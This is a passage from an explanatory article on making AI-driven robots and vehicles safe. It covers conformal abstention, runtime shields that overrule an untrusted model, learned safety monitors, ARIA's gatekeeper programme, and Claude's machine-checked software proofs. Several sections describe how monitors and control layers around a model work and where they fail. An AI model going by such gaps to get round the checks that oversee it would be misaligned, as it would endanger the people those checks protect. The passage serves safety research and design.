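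Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until the forecasts become accurate. In a game where a model had to protect a password, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and reduced the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of about three. The training repeatedly divides a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, so the model can learn only from kinds of failure that appear in the collection.

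## Calibrated abstention for vision-language models and robots

One way to lower a model's failure rate, rather than only put a limit on it, is to let the model abstain on cases it would probably get wrong and leave them to a person or a simpler system. This requires a threshold for how unsure the model must be before it abstains. The model's own confidence is a poor guide because large models can be confidently wrong. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using held-out cases with known answers. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data, so it works the same way for a model of any size.

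### Ranking a new case among old ones

The method starts with a score $s$ that is high when the model finds the correct answer implausible, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives that answer. Engineers compute the score for $m$ held-out cases and sort the results from lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to highest, $s_{(m)}$. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score $s_{(k)}$ with

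$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Now a new case arrives with score $s_{m+1}$. Exchangeability means that the $m+1$ cases could have come in any order with the same probability. If no two scores are equal, the new score is therefore equally likely to be the lowest of the $m+1$, the highest or anything in between. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower, so

$$P\big(s_{m+1} \le s_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{m+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

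Ties can only raise this probability. For each new case, the method returns the set of all answers that score at or below the threshold, and this set contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If $m$ is too small, $k$ is $m+1$ and there is no $k$-th score to use as the threshold, so the set must include every answer. An error rate of 0.1 percent therefore requires at least 999 calibration cases.

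With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every answer that the model gives at least a 20 percent probability. If the stop-or-go model gives "stop" 70 percent and "go" 30 percent, both stay in the set and the car hands over control. If it gives "stop" 95 percent, only "stop" remains.

The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, but a company usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold. Coverage, the share of new cases whose set contains the correct answer, then depends on which 99 cases the company drew. For continuous scores, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Nine calibration sets in ten give coverage between about 84.7 and 94.4 percent, and one in a hundred gives less than 82 percent. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit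 and colleagues (2023) therefore choose a stricter threshold, so that coverage reaches the target with 99 percent confidence. With 99 cases, this would mean using the 96th score instead of the 90th. They used 400 cases, which makes the correction smaller.

### Asking a person to choose

Ren and colleagues built KnowNo, a system on which much of the later work on robots that ask for help is based. It has four steps:

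1. A language model receives a text description of the scene, for example from an object detector, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is correct, and its probabilities for the five letters provide the scores.
3. The conformal threshold removes the implausible actions.
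4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the remaining actions, or stops the robot if none is right.

For example, someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. If the actions for both bowls stay in the set, the robot asks which bowl to use. As long as the person answers correctly, the robot can fail only when the correct action is missing from the set, so the coverage guarantee also applies to task completion.

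This guarantee is an average over all cases, and the error rate can be much higher when the robot acts without asking for help. Suppose the set contains a single action in 30 percent of cases, and the correct action is missing from the set in 10 percent of all cases. If all of those misses occur when the set contains a single action, the robot is wrong in a third of the cases in which it doesn't ask.

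### Limiting errors among the answers given

*Look Again Before You Abstain* limits that rate directly, for claims that a photograph contains some object. Its score measures how much the model's probability for the claim drops when a black image replaces the photograph. For each threshold on a fixed list, the method counts the calibration claims it would accept and how many of those are false, then computes a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the false share. It uses the lowest threshold whose limit meets the target. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the method divides its total error allowance of 10 percent among them.

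The main experiment used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3,000 images with one claim each, half of them for calibration. In one version, the model could look again at enlarged parts of the image when the first score was borderline. The table shows how many claims each version answered, averaged over 300 random splits of the data.

| Permitted share of false claims | One look | Second look, recalibrated | Second look, old threshold |
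|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 60% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 80% |

The results in the last column exceeded the limit in every split, even though they look best. Enlarged crops raise the scores of false claims as well as true ones, and the old threshold was set using scores without crops. Even a change that improves the model can therefore invalidate its calibration. At the 5 percent limit, the recalibrated second look did worse than a single look because it had to divide its allowance among 119 combinations of settings instead of 17.

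Abstaining on 68 percent of claims to keep errors below 10 percent makes a model much less useful. When LLaVA wrote its own captions, 20.6 percent of the sampled claims were false, and the recalibrated method could keep only 34 percent of all sampled claims at the same error limit. Newer models do not necessarily abstain less. On a standard benchmark, a looser version of the method without a strict guarantee answered 9 to 18 percent of claims with Qwen3-VL and 7 to 36 percent with LLaVA-1.5, depending on how hard the claims were.

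In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) try to limit the same kind of rate for a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, in ten pick-and-place tasks. The system generates eight versions of the next movement by adding random noise, and a scorer picks the best. A small network then predicts whether this movement will press too hard on something, and the robot abstains from moving if the predicted risk is above the threshold. The force limit depends on the task, because the forces in human demonstrations ranged from under 30 newtons for cream cheese to about 250 for butter. With 375 calibration decisions and a target of 5 percent, the share of executed movements that were unsafe fell from 8.6 to 3.1 percent. The robot abstained on 20 percent of decisions, and task success rose from 68 to 71 percent.

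The paper's theorem does not guarantee the measured 3.1 percent. Singh and colleagues claim to limit the unsafe share of executed movements, but their formula limits unsafe movements as a share of all decisions, including decisions to decline. Even a robot with a useless score could satisfy the formula by declining at random. If it executed a random 58 percent of its movements, unsafe ones would make up 5 percent of all decisions but still 8.6 percent of those it executed.

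Something like this seems to have happened in the experiments. Disagreement among the eight versions tracked the amount of added noise almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98) and had practically no relation to safety, although it looks like a natural sign of uncertainty. With disagreement as the score, the unsafe share of executed movements met the 5 percent target in only 12 percent of random splits, compared with 86 percent for the trained predictor (94 percent in another of the paper's tables).

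### Alarms and refusals

A robot can also begin a task well and fail partway through. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to read a vision-language-action model's internal vectors and produce a failure score at every moment. If the score crosses a threshold that varies over time, the robot stops or a person takes over. *SAFE* calibrates this threshold on successful runs, which guarantees that at most a share $\alpha$ of new successful runs will set off an alarm. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *FailureSpot* (2026) also calibrates its detector on successful runs.

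*SAFE* calibrated each detector on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. False alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. *SAFE* also used the calibration runs to choose the detector's settings, which can make the threshold too low. On a real robot arm, the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 87 percent of the time for familiar tasks but only 64 percent for new ones, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

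To limit missed failures, one has to calibrate on failures. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, do this for a system that rewords a robot's instructions as it works. The vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$ controls the arm, and a separate vision-language model generates its next instruction based on the scene. Rewording often helps, but sometimes the robot does better with the original instruction. A third component predicts from the first camera image how much rewording will help, and the system does not reword if the predicted benefit is too low.

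Jeong and colleagues set this threshold using only the calibration runs in which rewording did harm. The ranking argument then applies to those $m$ runs alone, so a new harmful case gets past the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. They collected 20 calibration runs for each combination of task and altered scene or wording, and set $\alpha$ to 10 percent. The uncalibrated version refused whenever the predicted benefit was negative.

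| | Simulation, uncalibrated | Simulation, calibrated | Real robot, uncalibrated | Real robot, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded when this did harm | 38.9% | 9.3% | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| Reworded when this did no harm | 70.2% | 67.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Refused, all runs | 43.4% | 57.7% | 9.7% | 24.7% |

Both calibrated systems met the target. The real-robot percentages correspond to 55 and 2 of 90 harmful runs. Since each combination of task and scene had 30 runs, the 90 probably came from three combinations, which is weaker evidence than 90 unrelated cases. Refusals had little effect on task success in simulation, which was 70.9 percent with no refusals, 75.0 percent with uncalibrated refusals and 76.0 percent with calibrated ones.

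"Harm" here means a lower chance of completing the task. After a refusal the robot still acts on the original instruction, so the guarantee does not limit dangerous movements. But the same method would suit the stop-or-go model. Engineers could calibrate only on scenes with a person in the lane and let the car go only when the model's probability of "go" is above the resulting threshold. In new scenes with a person, the car would then go at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, but it would also make more unnecessary stops on empty roads.

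### Whole routes instead of single steps

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and a small error rate at each step adds up. If ten steps are independent and each is right 90 percent of the time, only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, of runs are free of error. Dependence between steps can raise this share to 90 percent, if the errors all fall in the same runs, or lower it to zero, if every run contains exactly one error. Requiring 99 percent accuracy at each step would guarantee that at least 90 percent of runs are free of error under any kind of dependence, but the robot would ask for help more often.

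Even the rate for a single step is hard to guarantee, because consecutive steps are not exchangeable. Each action affects what the camera sees next, and a robot that has taken a wrong turn may see things that never came up in calibration. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) measured this effect in *ENCP*, using models that follow written directions through scanned buildings by choosing among nearby viewpoints. They calibrated one model, DUET, on individual steps with a target of 90 percent, but its prediction sets contained the correct move at only 85.4 percent of steps in new buildings.

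Feliren and colleagues address this by treating a whole route as one case. The route's score is the highest score of any correct move along it, so if that score is below the threshold, every correct move is in the set for its step. The ranking argument then requires only that the routes be exchangeable. KnowNo had already done this for plans with a fixed number of steps, and Feliren and colleagues extended it to routes of any length.

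With this change, coverage rose to 96.5 percent of steps, but the average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7. Feliren and colleagues also simulated a helper who always knew the right move. Without help, DUET completed 71.2 percent of routes. When it asked about every set with more than one move, it completed 98.8 percent, with an ask rate of 68.7 percent. When it asked only about sets of more than eight moves, it completed 91.1 percent, with an ask rate of 32.3 percent. They point out that the guarantee does not cover the routes with help, since each correction changes what the model sees afterwards.

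The 96.5 percent is also a share of steps, whereas the theorem applies to whole routes. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, whole-route coverage was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In new buildings, it missed the target in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies whole-run calibration to a robot that searches a home for an object such as a bed. GPT-5 Nano scores the possible moves, and the robot discards those that score below a threshold. If none are left, it backtracks instead of asking for help. The threshold came from 500 simulated searches and was meant to keep a successful path available in at least 70 percent of new ones. The success rate rose from 81.0 to 86.0 percent in one set of 200 simulated trials and from 68.5 to 77.0 percent in another. On a real robot, successes rose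 from 16 to 20 out of 24 searches, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The guarantee adds little here, because the uncalibrated robot already succeeded in 81 percent of searches, well above the guaranteed 70 percent. For the real robot, the guaranteed success rate was only 55 percent. The proof also assumes that the robot has enough time to try every move it has kept, and that real apartments are exchangeable with simulated ones. Chen and colleagues list the second assumption among the method's limitations.

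### An average over scenes

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input if the inputs may follow any continuous distribution. As with a certified failure rate, the average can hide frequent failures in a small group of cases. If scenes with a person make up only 5 percent of those the delivery van meets, a 1 percent limit on unsafe answers without a handover would still let the van drive on in one in five of those scenes.

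Calibrating each group of cases separately reduces this problem. When Singh and colleagues used a single threshold for all ten tasks they tested, the unsafe share met the 5 percent target in 94 percent of splits overall but in only 71 percent for the ketchup bottle task. With separate thresholds, the worst task met the target in 93 percent of splits, but abstentions rose from 20 to 26 percent of decisions. Each group also needs its own calibration cases. Guaranteeing an error rate of 0.1 percent in scenes with a person requires at least 999 such scenes, or about 20,000 scenes drawn at random.

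The system must also identify which group a new case belongs to before it can apply that group's threshold. A robot told to pick up ketchup can identify the group from its instruction. But a van that fails to detect a pedestrian cannot select the threshold for scenes with pedestrians, so it would have to use that threshold in every scene.

### When the surroundings change

The calibration no longer holds in a new environment, as the results for new buildings and new tasks show. If engineers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can give more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. Suppose 10 of 99 calibration scenes were rainy and the van moves to a city where half are. Each rainy scene then counts about nine times as much as a dry one. By a common rule of thumb, the 99 weighted scenes carry only as much information as 36 unweighted ones, so the threshold becomes less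 reliable. Feliren and colleagues note that this correction requires the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each case. Engineers have to estimate that ratio for camera images, and reweighting can't correct for snow if the calibration set contains no snowy scenes.

Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. After decision $i$, let $e_i$ be 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and update the threshold $\tau$ by

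$$\tau_{i+1} = \tau_i + \gamma\,(e_i - \alpha),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss raises the threshold, which makes later sets larger, and a success lowers it slightly. Adding up the updates over $T$ decisions gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} e_i = \alpha + \frac{\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1}{\gamma T}.$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot move far outside that range. When the threshold is above 1, every answer is in the set, so there are no misses and the threshold falls. When it is below 0, the set is empty, so every case is a miss and the threshold rises. The last term therefore shrinks as $T$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the average error after 1,000 decisions is within about 2 percentage points of $\alpha$, even if the decisions depend on one another and the surroundings keep changing.

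This works only if someone tells the system the correct answer after every decision, including those in which it acted alone. The limit also applies only to the long-run average, so misses can cluster just after a change, such as in the first minutes of a snowstorm, and for a van one of those misses could be a collision. The average stays within the limit even when an attacker chooses the scenes, but a single miss may be enough for the attacker to succeed.

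## Guarantees from a shield around the model

A van can be safe even if its driving model is not, provided that something simpler can overrule the model in time. Engineers who take this approach certify the parts around the model. They prove nothing about the network's weights and assume that the model might output anything.

### An untrusted controller and a trusted brake

The classic design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. A main controller, which may be a vision-language-action model, proposes an action. A monitor checks whether the system could still reach a safe state after that action. If not, a backup controller takes over and usually brakes to a halt. The monitor and the backup controller together form a runtime shield.

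The safety requirement is that the van touches nobody while it is moving, since a person can always walk into a parked van. The proof is by induction. The van starts at a standstill. Before each step, the monitor checks that the proposed action followed by a full braking manoeuvre cannot hit anyone. If the check succeeds, the van carries out the action and still has a verified way to stop. If it fails, the van carries out the braking manoeuvre that the monitor verified one step earlier. The van therefore always has a verified way to stop. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chose its action, so the size of the model makes no difference.

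The monitor checks that a manoeuvre cannot hit anyone by comparing two reachable sets. One contains every position the van could occupy before it stops, and the other every position a person could reach in that time. If the sets do not overlap, a collision is impossible under the stated limits on speed and braking. Exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute, so the monitor uses larger sets that contain them. As in bound propagation, overestimating is safe: it can cause unnecessary stops but not missed collisions. The calculation involves a few positions and speeds instead of millions of neurons.

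### A braking distance in numbers

Suppose the van travels at speed $v$, its brakes respond after a delay $\tau$, and it then slows at a rate of at least $a$. A person ahead can approach at speed $w$, and the distance sensor may be wrong by up to $e$. If the sensor reports a distance $d$, braking now is certain to be enough when

$$d \;\ge\; v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right) + e.$$

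The first two terms are the distance the van covers before it stops, and the third is the distance the person covers in the same time. For $w$, engineers can use the 2.0 metres per second that the machine-safety standard ISO 13855 sets as the greatest human speed, according to Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a sensor error of 0.5 metres, the van needs these distances:

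| Speed | Dry road ($a$ = 5 m/s²) | Wet road (3 m/s²) | Ice (1 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 7.1 m | 10.1 m | 25.1 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 18.1 m | 27.4 m | 74.1 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 34.1 m | 53.1 m | 148.1 m |

Suppose the van is travelling at 10 metres per second on a dry road, the sensor reports a person 20 metres ahead, and the model outputs "go". Over a step of 0.1 seconds, the gap can shrink by at most 1.2 metres, to 18.8 metres. This is above the 18.1-metre minimum, so the monitor allows the step. Another step could reduce the gap to 17.6 metres, so the monitor then overrides the model and brakes.

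The inequality is easy to prove, but the numbers in it are assumptions about the world. If the shield assumes a dry road and the road is icy, the van can hit the person even though the software works perfectly. A running child can also exceed the assumed 2 metres per second.

Cautious assumptions force the van to drive slowly. Someone on the pavement one metre from the lane could step into it within half a second, so the shield has to treat that person as already in the lane. If the person is 5 metres ahead, the formula limits the van to about 13 km/h even on a dry road.

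### Braking gradually with a barrier function

A monitor that switches straight from "go" to full braking gives a rough ride. A control barrier function limits the model's actions more and more as danger approaches. It is a function $h$ of the system's state that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe, and the shield allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h$$

for some constant $\kappa > 0$. The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. At zero it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

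For a stationary person and brakes without delay, one can take $h = d - v^2/2a$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. If $u$ is the van's acceleration, then $dh/dt = -v - vu/a$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 10 metres per second on a dry road, with $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the van may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² when the person is 40 metres away. At 30 metres it may not speed up, at 20 it must slow by at least 2.5 m/s², and at 10 it must brake fully. If the model proposes an acceleration that is not allowed, the shield substitutes the nearest allowed value. Such a value always exists while $h$ is not negative, because full braking then satisfies the condition. A real controller acts at intervals rather than continuously, so it also needs a margin for the van's movement between actions.

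### The distance has to come from somewhere

Both methods need $d$, which can't be derived from a proof about brakes. A shield can have an easier task than the model, because it only has to establish that the lane ahead is empty and doesn't have to recognise a pedestrian. A laser or radar sensor can measure whether the lane is empty more directly than a camera. But these sensors can miss a person behind a parked car, and they may report a cloud of steam as an obstacle.

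Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) state this assumption in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. Their shield is valid only if the map of free space is correct to the sensor's specified confidence. They exclude blind spots, loads that the robot model leaves out, and non-rigid obstacles, which, taken literally, include people.

A separate sensor helps most if it fails at different times from the model. Suppose that when a person is in the lane, the model wrongly outputs "go" once in a thousand times and the range sensor misses the person once in a thousand times. If the two errors are independent, they occur together once in a million times. If fog causes both, they could occur together once in a thousand times, and the shield would add nothing. A shield that relies on the model's own camera is especially prone to shared failures.

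### Robot arms that watch people through cameras

Thumm and colleagues tried to quantify the perception assumption for a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. They built on SARA shield, an existing system that applies the induction argument and reachable sets described above to robot arms. Earlier shields of this kind always assumed worst-case human motion and often required the person to wear tracking markers.

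The new version works from two cameras:

1. A neural network finds the person's joints in each camera image, and the system combines the two views into a three-dimensional pose.
2. A second network predicts the next poses and how uncertain each joint's position is.
3. Calibration on held-out recordings sets the radius of a sphere around each predicted joint, so that the true joint lies inside with a chosen probability.
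4. SARA shield uses these spheres in place of the worst-case human motion.

In tests, the calibrated sets had about 1/7.6 of the volume of sets based on the ISO speed limit, which for a sphere means about half the radius. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the ISO-based sphere must allow for a hand moving 0.6 metres, while a calibrated sphere might allow for about 0.3 metres. The robot can therefore work much closer to the person.

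Thumm and colleagues bound the probability of a dangerous failure at $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, with 99.999 percent confidence. Collaborative robots commonly aim for performance level d of the standard ISO 13849-1, which requires a probability below $10^{-6}$ per hour. Thumm and colleagues describe their result as necessary but not sufficient for that level. Showing such a low rate by observation alone would take about 12 million hours without a dangerous failure, so they estimated it from a limited set of motion recordings.

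The bound applies to a test distribution in which the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's workspace. If the risk is proportional to that time, a person who worked there continuously would face 26 times the hourly risk, or about 25 times the upper limit for level d. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout and that new motions are exchangeable with the calibration recordings.

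The main method calibrates a separate threshold for each joint and each future moment, but a collision check needs all the spheres to be right at once, so the chances of error can add up. With 15 joints and 20 future moments, there are 300 spheres. If each misses with probability one in a million, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 300 in a million. Thumm and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this problem by using a single threshold for the whole predicted motion.

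Exchangeability is unlikely to hold in unfamiliar situations, so a separate detector checks for unusual inputs. When it finds one, the system falls back on its earlier predictions. In real operation, this reduced interruptions by 24 percent compared with stopping. But the guarantee does not cover unusual inputs that the detector misses.

### Shields that learn what is dangerous

Hazards such as spilling and burning lack the simple equations that describe braking, so researchers have tried shields based on a latent world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after an action. A classifier then labels the predicted states safe or unsafe. The shield has the same structure as before, but both its description of the world and its definition of danger come from data.

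In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested such a shield on a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The shield was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, it did so in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed in 85 percent of trials, because colour images reveal little about temperature.

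An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown most of this problem. A simple classifier using the colour camera's features labelled 87.0 percent of test cases correctly, but its accuracy fell to 62.6 percent when the safe and unsafe classes were given equal weight. Guessing would score 50 percent on that measure.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

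Kim and colleagues found two partial remedies. Using the extra sensors during training helped the wax model even when the robot later had only a colour camera, and calibrating the alarm threshold helped with the rice. Both made the robot more cautious. Neither gives a guarantee like the one for braking, because the learned state may lack the quantity that determines whether an action is safe. A calibrated guarantee about the learned state may also fail to hold in physical space. Thumm and colleagues cite a motion predictor that was calibrated in this way for 95 percent coverage, but its prediction sets contained the person's actual pose only 79.3 percent of the time.

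Zhong and colleagues give the learned model a smaller role. A vision-language-action model and other planners propose 8 or 16 short action sequences, and a learned world model ranks them by predicted progress and risk. A fixed check based on the robot's geometry, joint limits and stopping distance then removes every sequence that breaks a rule. Since the world model can only reorder the sequences that pass, its errors cannot weaken the rules. If no sequence passes, the robot stops and can then back up, search for a new plan or ask a person to take control.

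In simulated manipulation tasks, this system completed 7 percentage points more tasks than one with the fixed check alone. The learned predictor missed 14 percent of collisions, compared with 21 percent for the comparison system, but 14 percent is still far too many for it to serve as the shield. The theorem also requires that the robot be able to stop safely from every state in which it operates. A van travelling at 10 metres per second with a person 10 metres ahead cannot stop safely, so the shield must prevent the van from entering that state.

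Short-range checks of this kind also miss harm that builds up over a whole task, such as leaving an empty pan on a hot stove. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of language-model agents. It calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but finds that the guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65 percent, leaving about a third of them.

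### From one shield to guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, generalises the shield to AI systems of any kind. The van already has the three components of this approach. The equations for braking and walking are the world model, the rule against contact while moving is the specification, and the overlap check is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same arrangement for much larger tasks, with a proof that anyone can check.

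Large tasks involve chance and ignorance, so the guarantee will often be a limit on the probability of harm. If experts cannot agree on one world model, the limit can apply to a whole set $\mathcal{W}$ of them. For a controller $\pi$, it then reads

$$P_W(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } W \in \mathcal{W}.$$

In the deployment scheme associated with this programme, called a gatekeeper, a powerful AI system would design the controller and write the proof. The controller would go into use only if a simple checker accepted the proof. People would need to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

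### ARIA's changes of direction

The largest public attempt to build this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in 2027. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

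ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the cancelled phase to software tools for modelling and proof.

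ARIA then cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the call was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than open chat access, but rapid progress had ended the hope that dangerous capabilities might not become openly available. The agency is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Existing projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their scheduled end.

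Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. Physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller remain a later goal.

None of these reasons is that a proof failed. But the cancelled call was the part of the programme most relevant to robots and vehicles, and it would have paid for demonstrations that could have supported the case for using gatekeepers in them.

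### The objection that no adequate world model exists

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about symbols rather than the world, and that nobody has a model of the world detailed enough to rule out most of the harms people fear from advanced AI. A braking equation is simple because a collision depends on a few measurable quantities, but whether advice will harm someone depends on that person's health, plans and friends, among many other things. The wax experiment is a small physical example of the same problem, since a shield whose model left out temperature could not protect against overheating.

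Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be complete, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. The van's shield works without any theory of why people cross roads, because it allows for movement in any direction up to a maximum speed. This is a good reply for collisions, but people's reactions to advice have no comparable limit, and a shield whose model allowed for every possible reaction would block every answer.

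A guarantee over a set of world models helps when experts disagree, but someone still has to justify the claim that the set contains an adequate model. Ammann's plan includes monitors that check during operation whether new observations fit the world model, and such a monitor could hand control to a backup. That works if the monitor detects a mismatch before harm occurs and if there is a safe state to return to, such as a complete stop, which is usually possible for a van but not for an aircraft in flight.

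The remaining option is to use shields only in settings that people can model, such as a warehouse or a power grid. This accepts the objection for open settings. Ammann's plan makes a similar concession for scientific models of climate, ecology and the economy, where the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. The objection therefore matters little for shields against specific physical hazards, but it is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee a general assistant does no harm.

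### Proofs for ordinary software

A shield is a computer program, so its guarantee no longer holds if that program crashes. Until recently, proving that a program is correct took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written such proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor executes.

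The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 points at which data enters the libraries. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks.

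The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the headline of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

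Nobody has to read all those lines, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. Most neural network verifiers still lack this safeguard.

The guarantee still depends on a model of the computer. The libraries' proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. Most PCs and servers use the more complicated x86 design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Proofs about compiled code also remove the need to trust the compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions.

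When proofs are easy to produce, the work shifts to deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in *The proof is in the spec*, drawing on their experience at a verification company. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes an example from the cryptographic library in Windows, where AI agents write the proofs and people review the formal versions of the published standards.

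Software with machine-checked proofs can still fail if the specification leaves something out. The blog kirancodes.me describes a crash in lean-zip, a compression library with such proofs. A 156-byte file could be labeled as holding several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory. The proofs covered compression and decompression but not the code that reads the file's header. AI cannot yet reliably replace people in writing specifications. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models correctly translated only 25 to 34 percent of plain-language planning tasks into a formal language.

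### Why cheap proofs help the shield more than the weights

The van's monitor suits this kind of proof because it takes only a few numbers as input and its specification is the braking inequality. An AI system could plausibly prove that the compiled monitor never crashes and that it evaluates the inequality correctly for every sensor reading, even with rounding. Another proof could show that the operating system prevents the driving model from altering the monitor's memory or blocking the brake signal. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified software of this kind, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on a piloted helicopter.

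Some gaps would remain. A brake command that arrives a second late is dangerous even if the program never crashes, so the proof has to cover timing as well. Vehicle computers also run many tasks at once, which the proofs for the 123 libraries do not cover. A proof about code also cannot establish that the road is dry or that the sensor has detected the person.

An AI system could probably prove that the code running the driving model never crashes on any image, but the same proof would hold for a model that answered "go" every time it saw a pedestrian. For the libraries, "does not crash" is a useful requirement that a computer can check. A similarly useful requirement for the driving model would need a definition of a pedestrian in pixels, which is missing.

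A precise requirement would not be enough either. Programmers write code in functions and loops, each with a purpose, so a proof can establish a fact about one part and reuse it for every input. A trained network's behaviour is spread over billions of weights that nobody designed, so there may be no short proof for even the best prover to find.

Networks also lack many of the properties people want them to have. After Claude found a bug in a library, it could repair a few lines and prove the repaired version correct. But if a verifier finds an image that makes a network fail, there is usually no single weight to repair. Retraining changes many weights at once, so the proof has to start again.

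AI can still help a little with this problem, for example by writing the compact proofs that people now write by hand for small transformers. Those proofs would still need an explanation of most of the network's behaviour, which nobody has for large models.

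## What the impossibility theorems rule out

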